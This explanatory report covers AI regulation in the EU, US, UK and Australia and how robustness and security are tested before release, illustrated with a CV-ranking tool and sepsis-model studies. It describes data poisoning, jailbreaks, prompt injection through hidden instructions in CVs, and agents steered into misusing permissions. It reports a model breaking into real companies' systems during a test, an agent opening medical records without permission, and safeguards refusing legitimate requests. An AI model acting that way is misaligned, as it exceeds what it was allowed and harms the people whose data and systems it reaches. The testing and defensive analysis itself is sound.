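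A provider that wants more help can apply to join a regulatory sandbox, in which a public authority supervises the development and testing of a new system for a limited time. Article 57 requires each EU country to have at least one, alone or jointly with others. The amendment moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 August 2027. It also allowed the Commission's AI Office to set up an EU-wide sandbox for certain systems, including those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider.

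The company and the authority agree on a plan, which can include a trial on real people with safeguards the two sides negotiate. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined under the AI Act for what happens, but it remains liable to anyone it harms. The authority can suspend the test, and at the end it writes a report that the company can use as evidence when seeking to release the product. The public sees the report only if both sides agree.

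A sandbox would suit a small company that is unsure what the law requires of the ranking tool, especially since small firms can normally join for free. But the authority may take up to three months to decide on an application, compared with the 30-day limit under Article 60.

Article 60 originally applied only to the sensitive uses in Annex III. Legislators extended it to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. They also added Article 60a for Section B, which includes cars, aircraft, trains and, since the amendment, machinery. Under Article 60a, each country chooses whether to allow trials. A country that does must first adopt a legal framework and notify the Commission, and the provider must agree a testing plan with the responsible authority. Most of the other conditions in Article 60 also apply, including consent, qualified oversight and incident reports.

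The requirement that people can reverse and disregard the output does not carry over. The regulation gives no reason, but an obvious one is that once a car has hit someone, nobody can reverse its decision to keep going.

The consent rule would not have protected Elaine Herzberg either, because the Act defines the subject of a trial as a person who participates in it, and a pedestrian crossing the road is not a participant. Bystanders depend on whatever the authority requires in the testing plan and on the rest of the framework, which must ensure "a high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights.

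### When the duties start

| Date | What applies in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General start date of the Act, including Article 60 on trials |
| 2 August 2027 | Each country must have a working sandbox |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 9 and 15, and the other release requirements, for Annex III uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same requirements for systems in Annex I products |

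The amendment delayed the release requirements for hiring tools, originally due in August 2026, by 16 months and those for Annex I products, originally due in August 2027, by 12 months. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

Because legislators postponed the rules for releases but not Article 60, a company that tests its hiring tool on 300 people now appears to face more duties under the Act than one that sells the tool without a trial. It is uncertain how far an authority could enforce Article 60 before December 2027, because the postponed rules include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. A company could argue that no tool is high-risk yet.

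Article 111(2) exempts some products for longer. For example, a tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 can still be sold after the deadline, even to new customers, without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A provider that often retrains or redesigns its model may lose this exemption quickly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

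### Whether the delay was justified

The reasons legislators gave in the regulation's preamble were that the technical standards and the national authorities were late, which had made compliance more costly than expected. A company that had to prove an "appropriate" level of robustness in August 2026 would have had no official method for measuring it and, in some countries, no authority to ask. It might have spent heavily on tests that did not count under the eventual standard. Small firms would have suffered most, since they can't easily pay to repeat the tests.

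Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, replied that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU had only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and postponing those demands doesn't reduce them. The amendment left the text of Articles 9 and 15 unchanged. Someone who thinks the Act demands too little could make nearly the same complaint, because a duty that begins in December 2027 doesn't help a person whom a hiring tool misjudges early that year.

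The amendment made trials possible for many more products, but its delay helps robustness and security only if the standards and authorities are in place before the new dates. The preamble calls on the Commission to have its supporting measures ready in time, but the new dates apply whether or not it does. Another postponement is plausible. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning, and as less stable for that reason. Companies that expect the rules to change again have a reason to put off preparing for them.

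The case for delay is also stronger for some duties than for others. It is reasonable to wait for a standard before requiring firms to prove a particular level of resistance to attack. But a provider doesn't need a standard to write down its own pass mark before a test, or to tell customers which CV layouts its tool misreads, so legislators could have kept those duties on the original timetable.

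### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which don't depend on the high-risk list. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models must evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that does the evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

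These rules soon came into question. On 18 September 2026 Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, much as models from OpenAI and Anthropic had done. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU maintains its powers are sufficient, but legal experts doubt how far those powers reach in such cases.

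The wording of Article 2(8) helps to explain the doubt. It exempts the testing of unreleased models as well as systems, except in real-world conditions. That phrase describes a planned trial of a system in its intended use, so it doesn't fit well with an exercise that accidentally got out of what its makers believed was a sealed laboratory. Article 60 doesn't cover the exercise, because it applies to high-risk systems and a general model in a hacking exercise isn't one.

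### The United States

The US federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at cyberattacks, with a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, decides which models qualify. The departments had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

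The order expressly bars using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that officials completed the framework by the deadline and that the government is inviting laboratories to take part voluntarily. Officials had still not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that even the range of models it covers was unclear.

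A government that tests a model before the first trusted partner receives it can find a danger while very few people have access. However, the tests measure only how much damage the model could do in an attacker's hands. They do not establish whether the model works reliably, whether outsiders can manipulate it, or whether the developer's own test environment is secure. Insecure test environments were behind several of the 2026 incidents.

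Three states have passed compulsory laws for developers of the largest models:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which roughly means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.
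- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. Developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November 2026.
- Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

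Under California's law, giving a model to an outside organisation mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so an external test like those at Irregular would not trigger the duty to publish. The developer's framework must still cover catastrophic risks from its own internal use of a model. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have to qualify on another ground, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

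These state laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws. The federal Justice Department had also joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenging a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

### Britain and Australia

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, has 13 principles that cover a system from design to retirement. Under the ninth, on testing, developers "shall" put every model and system through a security assessment before releasing it, and the organisations that operate a system "shall" test it before deploying it. They "should" use independent security testers with relevant skills. "Shall" binds only those who choose to follow the code, but a customer can write the code into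 a contract and hold the supplier to it.

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and later into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Neither is a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so meeting them does not give a provider the presumption of complying with the Act. Both deal with security, so a hiring tool could meet them and still rank applicants badly.

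In July 2025 Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees government technology, published a technical standard for AI in federal agencies. It separates what agencies "must" do from what they "should" do. Agencies must test how a system copes with faults, invalid inputs and long periods of heavy load. Red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, is a "should". Putting accidents ahead of attacks is questionable for a system that accepts files from the public, because an agency could meet every "must" without finding out what its hiring tool does with a CV that contains hidden instructions.

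### How the rules compare

| Rules | Is testing compulsory? | Does the duty reach trials? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, with conditions of their own | An authority approves trials; providers assess most Annex III releases themselves |
| US federal framework | No | Government access can come before the first limited release | Federal agencies |
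| California, New York and Illinois | Developers must publish safety frameworks | California's covers internal use, but not the sharing of a model for evaluation as a release | State officials, plus independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Only for those who adopt them | Yes, if the trial puts the system into operation | Developers and operators, preferably with independent testers |
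| Australian government standard | "Must" tests for federal agencies | Tests come before live use, so before a trial on real cases | The agency itself |

The 300 applicants would have very different protection in Paris, London and Canberra. In Paris, the company would need an approved plan and the applicants' consent. In London, the AI code would not stop the employer from starting immediately, though data-protection and equality law would still apply. In Canberra, a federal agency would have to complete the "must" tests first, but a supermarket would not.

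In New York City, a CV-ranking program would fall under a city law. Since 2023 the law has required employers that use such tools to have an independent auditor check them for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and to notify candidates. The audit does not cover robustness or security. A tool that scored every CV at random could pass it, because random scores treat all groups alike. Neither the federal framework nor the RAISE Act would apply, because both concern the most powerful models and a CV-ranking program is far less powerful.

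## How is robustness tested before release?

Until the EU's harmonised standards are ready, providers have to choose their own robustness tests. They need to start with a claim precise enough to be proved false. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) expect such a claim to identify the system or component, the acceptable behaviour, the change it must withstand and the passing result. For the two-layout test of the ranking tool, the claim could be that the scores for one-column and two-column versions of the same CV differ by no more than five points for at least 99% of applicants.

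A tool that passes this test might still fail on a photograph of a CV or when its database crashes, so testers combine several methods.

### Held-out data

Developers usually set aside part of their data before training and test the finished model on it. The company behind the ranking tool might train on 40,000 past applications and hold out another 10,000. The held-out applications are new to the model, but they come from the same employers and years as the ones it trained on.

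Testers measure how many answers are right or, for a system that gives scores, the area under the curve (AUC). For a hiring tool, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom recruiters invited scores higher than a randomly chosen one whom they rejected. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A pass means that the model has learned patterns that hold beyond its training examples, at least for similar cases, but they may not be the right patterns. If past recruiters undervalued people who had taken career breaks, a tool that copies their judgments will still do well on the held-out data. The score can also be too high if the same person applied twice and the developers put one application in the training data and the other in the held-out data.

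### New sites and groups

Testers can next vary where the data comes from, repeating the earlier measurements separately for each site and group. A pass means the system works at the places they tried. The best-known failure of this kind involves sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill.

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

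Researchers at the University of Michigan then ran their own test, published in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. On the records of 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, the model had an AUC of 0.63. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. It picked out only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an early warning could have helped most.

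The hospital's patients were only part of the explanation. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when clinicians intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after that point. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. A held-out test that used Epic's definition would not have revealed the problem.

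Conditions changed again when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched its alerts off that April after nurses complained. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

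Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's own figures, and it beat the first version at every site. However, when the researchers set the alert level at each site to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That level was 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's.

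The researchers advise every hospital to test the model locally. Their own test began after the four systems had started using the model, so its alerts may have influenced which patients doctors tested and treated for sepsis. That could have made the model look better than it was.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that clinical models built at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but not the reverse. Performance can also decline over time. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, researchers applied a sepsis model built on 2008–2010 data to intensive-care patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it originally did.

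The ranking tool's maker could run the equivalent test on applications from employers it has never worked with. It should publish the results for each group, because an average can hide a serious failure. If the tool reads 95% of 950 domestic CVs correctly but only half of 50 foreign ones, its overall score is still about 93%.

### Corrupted and rare inputs

Testers can also alter the inputs. With images, they add blur, fog or random noise at a stated strength and compare accuracy before and after. The system passes if its accuracy stays above a fixed minimum at that strength. For the ranking tool, they might add typing errors to a CV, delete its dates or photograph a printed copy at an angle.

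Robustness is harder to test when nobody knows the right answer. No authority can say that a CV deserves 71 points, for example, whereas a scan either shows a tumour or doesn't. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem. One way round it is metamorphic testing, which checks how the outputs for related inputs compare. Saving a CV as a PDF should leave its score unchanged, and adding a relevant qualification should not lower it. A tool that gives everyone 50 points would pass both checks, so testers still need some measure of accuracy.

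Random samples can miss rare inputs. If one applicant in 1,000 submits a CV in two alphabets, a random sample of 500 has about a 39% chance of including at least one. Testers therefore have to find or write a few hundred such CVs and report the results for them separately.

### Faults and heavy load

In fault injection, testers break parts of the system on purpose. They might make the PDF reader fail on every fifth file, or cut the connection to the database halfway through an upload. In a load test, they send far more work than usual, such as 5,000 applications in the hour before a deadline. They record how many tasks the system completes, how long it takes and what happens to the rest. The ranking tool would pass if its backup plan worked and every unreadable file reached a recruiter.

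Developers of AI agents seldom test for robustness. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that only 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects cover qualities such as security, speed and resilience, and most of those concern security. One reason is that the software for building agents rarely allows developers to inject faults.

Existing results are fairly good. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents and injected faults, such as failed logins and tool errors, with a probability of 20%. Most models did almost as well as they had without the faults. Many were more sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions than to the faults, which is odd, since a broken login would trouble a person much more than reading "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

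### Worst-case small changes

Tests with random blur or noise can miss the rare change that an attacker would look for. Worst-case robustness is a stricter standard. A system f meets it for a given input x if its output stays the same for every change δ smaller than a set size r, so that f(x + δ) = f(x).

Testers usually search for a small change to a picture that alters the classifier's answer. A program makes thousands of tiny adjustments, each time keeping those that bring the classifier closer to a mistake. The system fails the test if the program finds such a change within a set size limit. Finding none shows only that this particular search failed, and researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had survived earlier searches.

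A proof can rule out all harmful changes at once. Exact methods determine whether a harmful change exists, but in 2019 they could handle only networks of moderate size. Conservative methods either prove that no harmful change exists or give no answer, so they sometimes reject a robust system.

### A formal guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a guarantee that works for image classifiers of any size. Their method makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, asks the classifier to label every copy and returns the most common label. This voting system is called the smoothed classifier. Its answer cannot change as long as the change to the picture is smaller than

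R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- **R** is the radius of the guarantee. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the picture's colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **σ** (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, or how strong it is.
- **pA** is the probability that the original classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label.
- **pB** is the same probability for the runner-up.
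- **Φ⁻¹** converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Since 90% of the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. By symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The reason is easiest to see with only two possible labels. A small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds still overlap a great deal, so the share of copies with the original label can't fall far. In the worst case, a change of size d reduces that share from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. With the same numbers, this worst-case share reaches one half when d is 0.5 × 1.28, again 0.64, so the original label keeps its majority for any smaller change.

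Nobody can calculate pA and pB exactly for a large network, so testers estimate them from a sample of noisy copies and use a cautious lower limit for pA and upper limit for pB. This leaves a small, known chance that the guarantee is wrong.

The guarantee covers very little of what happens in real use. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. Darkening all of them by one step out of 255 makes a change of size 1.5, more than twice the guaranteed 0.64, though hardly anyone would notice it. The classifier may well handle that change, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Tilting the camera or smearing the lens usually changes the picture far more.

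The theorem also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so a wrong answer can be guaranteed too. Noise also makes the system less accurate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 was right 57% of the time. Its answer was both right and guaranteed against changes up to size 1.0 for 37% of pictures, and up to size 2.0 for 19%.

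This guarantee is no use for the ranking tool, because a small edit to a CV can matter more than a large one. Deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning, while a new template changes nearly every pixel on the page and should not affect the score. The company would first have to define which edits should leave a score unchanged, and then prove a guarantee for those edits.

### How much a clean result proves

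Most tests only sample the possible inputs, so a system that passes them all may still fail on other inputs. If a system fails with probability p, its chance of passing all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest failure rate consistent with passing every test at 95% confidence. A system with a higher failure rate would pass every test less than 5% of the time.

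| Tests without a failure | Failure rate could still be up to | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Suppose the software company draws 3,000 past applications at random, submits each in two layouts and finds that no score moves by more than five points. If employers later put a million applications through the tool, up to 1,000 people could still get a score that depends on their layout, though the real number might be zero.

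The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Thirty versions of each of 100 CVs do not amount to 3,000 independent tests, because a fault triggered by one person's job history may appear in all 30 versions of that CV. Testing on past applications from banks, however many there are, provides little evidence of how the system will handle applications to hospitals.

Pass marks that allow some failures need the same care. If 10 of 1,000 CVs fail, the observed rate is exactly the 1% limit in the claim at the start of this section, but the true rate could be as high as 1.7%. To show at 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, the company could allow only four failures in 1,000.

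Requiring no failures at all creates the opposite problem, because the company would probably reject a good product. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 uses, a tool that fails once in 2,000 has half the allowed rate, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for how many random cases testers need to estimate the true rate when they expect it to be about half the limit. For a limit of one in 1,000, they need about 7,700 cases.

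Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that the value of a clean result depends on how common the failure would be, and rejects the view that such results are worthless. Suppose a system's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on 520 tests, the size of one popular set of harmful prompts, multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies them by only 1.3, so a test of that size is nearly useless for rare failures.

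Readers can't do this arithmetic without knowing how many tests were run. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines near-zero results published by AI developers and notes that, because of rounding, a 0% reported without a count might not mean zero failures. When developers do give counts, they can measure different things. One of OpenAI's is the number of repeated attempts at a single task, whereas one of Anthropic's is the number of tasks, each of which the model attempted 30 times.

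### Agents that take many steps

A system becomes less reliable when it has to do many things in a row. If an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time, and any error ruins the task, it completes a 50-step task with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. To finish 99% of such tasks, it would need to get 99.98% of steps right. Huo and colleagues note that agents fixing problems in software projects often take more than 40 steps.

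The calculation is only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent. If the ranking tool becomes an agent that downloads applications, checks qualifications and books interviews, and it opens the wrong vacancy at step two, it may complete the remaining 48 steps correctly but for the wrong job. But agents can also notice and correct mistakes. If a reliable check followed every ten steps, and the agent could repeat a failed block once, the 61% would rise to about 96%.

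Testers therefore need to examine the agent's steps as well as the result. An agent might choose the right 20 candidates after opening medical records it had no permission to read. A test that checks only the final list would pass the agent.

#### Repeated runs

The same agent can also succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another, so researchers use two measures of success over repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time at rebooking a flight. Its pass@3 is about 97% and its pass^3 is 34%.

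Pass@k suits a programmer who can check three attempts and discard two. It is a poor measure for a hiring tool because an applicant normally gets only one attempt and can't tell whether it went well.

*DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) tests agents on analytical tasks with several stages, running each task three times. On one type of task, an agent running the model GLM-5.3-Flash solved 15 of 48 tasks every time, 11 only once or twice, and 22 never. Running the agent again might solve some of the 11, but probably few of the 22. The pattern varied with the model and the type of task. On one type, GPT-6 Astra solved each task either all three times or not at all. On another type, 11 of the 13 agents never solved a task all three times.

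Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency over a longer period. They ran each of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Where possible, they turned off the setting that makes a model's answers vary, but results still differed between runs.

The consistency score for each task was (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five gets 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models. Overall reliability, which also included robustness and how well agents judged their own chances of success, improved only slightly over 24 months, even though the models had become much more accurate. Reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on the general tasks.

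These results are a good reason not to assume that a more capable model is equally dependable. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. However, the results cover only two sets of tasks and one way of building an agent for each, and developers have since released stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

Many published scores don't show this variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a study that ran 500 tasks ten times each, says researchers too often report a success rate from a single run or leave out how many runs they did.

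*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping measures of reliability separate, because averaging them would let a high success rate offset a dangerous fault. For example, an employer would not consider an agent reliable if it handled 99 vacancies perfectly but sent rejection letters to all 300 applicants for the hundredth, even though its success rate would be 99%.

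Testers still have to judge how many runs and situations are enough. For ordinary software, they can measure how much of the code their tests have run, but Huo and colleagues found no widely accepted equivalent for agents.

### What a robustness auditor needs

An audit judges whether test results and other evidence support the provider's claim. To find out what audits need, Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements from 74 studies and asked 128 people with relevant experience to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable. The researchers added a 44th requirement, on outside suppliers, after comments from two respondents.

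The survey is weak evidence that the list is right. More than half of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness. They rated how sensible the requirements sounded, and nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow them find more faults. Still, most of the requirements follow from the problems already described. For the ranking tool, an auditor would need the following:

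- **A claim with limits.** The company must say what it has left out, such as handwritten CVs, as well as what it has tested.
- **Early advice from people who know the work.** Recruiters can point out which CVs cause trouble while the company is still choosing its tests and pass marks.
- **Enough access.** An auditor with "black-box" access can only submit CVs and read the scores. "White-box" access adds the model's internal values, and "outside-the-box" access adds things like documents, code, training data and the company's own test results. The report must say how any restriction limits its conclusion.
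- **Suitable data.** The test applications must include the relevant groups in sufficient numbers, and the auditor must know where they came from and how anyone has altered them.
- **Logs.** If a score looks wrong, the auditor must be able to find out which file the tool received and which version of the model read it.
- **Information about suppliers.** If the model comes from another firm that refuses to be examined, the auditor can't vouch for it and must say so.
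- **Independence.** The report should disclose who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether the auditor helped to build the tool.
- **Evidence that repairs work.** Adding distorted CVs to the training data may make the tool more robust but less accurate on ordinary ones, so the auditor needs results from before and after.

All this could cost a small company more than it earns from the tool, and some respondents warned against overburdening low-risk systems. A program that only sorts applications by date doesn't need 30,000 tests. Owotogbe and colleagues accept that an audit may have to be smaller when money or time is short, as long as its conclusion is narrower too.

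They also want audits repeated at planned intervals and after important changes. If the supplier updates its model a week before the ranking tool goes on sale, the company should repeat the layout test before making the 1% claim to any employer.

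## How are security and misuse safeguards tested before release?

A random sample of CVs rarely includes one written to deceive a CV-ranking tool, so the tool's developer also needs tests in which people try to make it fail. With general-purpose models, users may also try to harm people who have never used the model, for example by asking a chatbot for help with a poison. Developers train these models to refuse such requests and add filters that block dangerous answers, then test whether determined users can get around both.

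### From a threat model to a release decision

The work starts with a threat model. For the ranking tool, the company might expect applicants who want a higher score and can only upload files, and criminals who want personal data and may have a stolen password. It should also write down which attackers it isn't trying to stop, such as a foreign intelligence service, so that buyers who need that protection, like a weapons manufacturer, know to choose another product.

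The testers next list every part of the system that those attackers could reach. Each part has its own kinds of attack:

- **Training data.** In data poisoning, someone tampers with the examples a model learns from, so that it picks up a false pattern or a hidden trigger. Work that AISI did with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in 2025 suggests this may be easier than researchers had believed.
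- **The model.** Thieves can steal the model file, build an imitation from its answers, or extract personal details that it absorbed in training.
- **Inputs.** An evasion attack alters an input so that the system misjudges it. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to give help it should refuse. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an e-mail or a CV.
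- **Connected tools.** An attacker who controls what an agent reads may steer it into misusing its own permissions, for example by forwarding private files.
- **Hosting.** Attackers can break into the servers, overload them, or tamper with software that the provider gets from other firms (a supply-chain attack).

Different parts of the system need different tests. The company can check where each application in the training data came from and who could have edited it. It can hire specialists to try to break into the servers. Inputs and connected tools usually need red teaming by people, programs or both. People are better at thinking of new attacks, while programs can try thousands of variations with little effort.

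When red-teamers get past a safeguard, the developers fix it and test again. They should try new variations as well as the original attack, because the fix may block only the file used in that attack. They should also check whether the fix has broken anything. For example, a filter that rejects every CV with white text would stop some hidden instructions but also reject an honest applicant whose name appears in white on a blue banner.

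Finally, the company compares the results with limits it set before testing began. It might require that hidden instructions change no score by more than five points in 3,000 attempts, and that no tester reaches another employer's data.

For the most capable models, thresholds often concern what a model can do, and a model that crosses one may still be released under different conditions. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the level the company calls "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), this means it can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step, if it has suitable tools and access. OpenAI released Astra with stronger restrictions and paused internal work with the model where that work did not yet meet its stricter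 security rules. An outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), also found that attackers could use Astra to threaten real systems, though the model had no success against fully hardened targets.

A risk threshold constrains a developer much less if the developer decides after testing what counts as crossing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which a version of the model with reduced safety training ran simulated political manipulation campaigns. In two scenarios it scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range Anthropic associates with its upper risk tier. Anthropic still classed the result as inconclusive, because the scores were near the test's maximum and the targets were simulated people. The fully trained model refused the tasks.

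Both of Anthropic's reasons are sound, but it knew before the test that the targets would be simulated. A stricter plan would have stated in advance what would follow from an inconclusive result. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) made a similar complaint about the next version's biology tests, agreeing that the model had not crossed the threshold but asking what higher score would have.

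### Testing a model with and without its safeguards

Developers test a language model both without its safeguards, to learn what it can do, and with them, to learn what users can get from it. Anthropic offers the same model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

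Version 5.1 performed very differently in hacking tests with its safeguards off and on. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in an old version of Firefox into full working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, though the test left out some of the browser's normal defences. Fable 5.1, the public version, passes suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, on most of its interfaces. This safeguard took effect so consistently in the tests that Anthropic concluded Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does.

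The first result indicates what someone would gain by stealing the model or defeating its safeguards, and therefore how strong those safeguards must be. The second indicates what a user can get from the model while the safeguards are working. A company that published only the second result could make a dangerous model look harmless.

Outside testers can accidentally mix up the two. When Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tested the earlier Fable 5, the older model answered about 8% of the tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, so the overall score combined the results of two models. Vals AI, another tester, published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

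Testers can also switch protections off one at a time. OpenAI has given UK AISI access to versions of its models without certain guardrails, and has disabled selected protections during tests. This lets testers find out which protection stops an attack and what would happen if it failed.

Safeguards can also block legitimate requests, so testers need to count both the harmful requests a model helps with and the legitimate ones it refuses. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, working as a coding agent without extra safeguards, 61 malicious requests and 61 acceptable ones about sensitive security work, ten times each. The model refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the acceptable ones. Claude Opus 5 refused fewer of the malicious requests (83.6%) but helped with more of the acceptable ones (99.7%).

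If a developer publishes the model file, people can run the model on their own machines without the developer's filters and train it further, so the test without safeguards matters most. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data was an effective safeguard for published models that work with proteins, but that further training might undo it.

### FAR.AI's comparison of safeguards

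In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published results from testing the leading models of four companies against the same attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on a broad range of requests in one field, so an attacker doesn't need a new method for each question.

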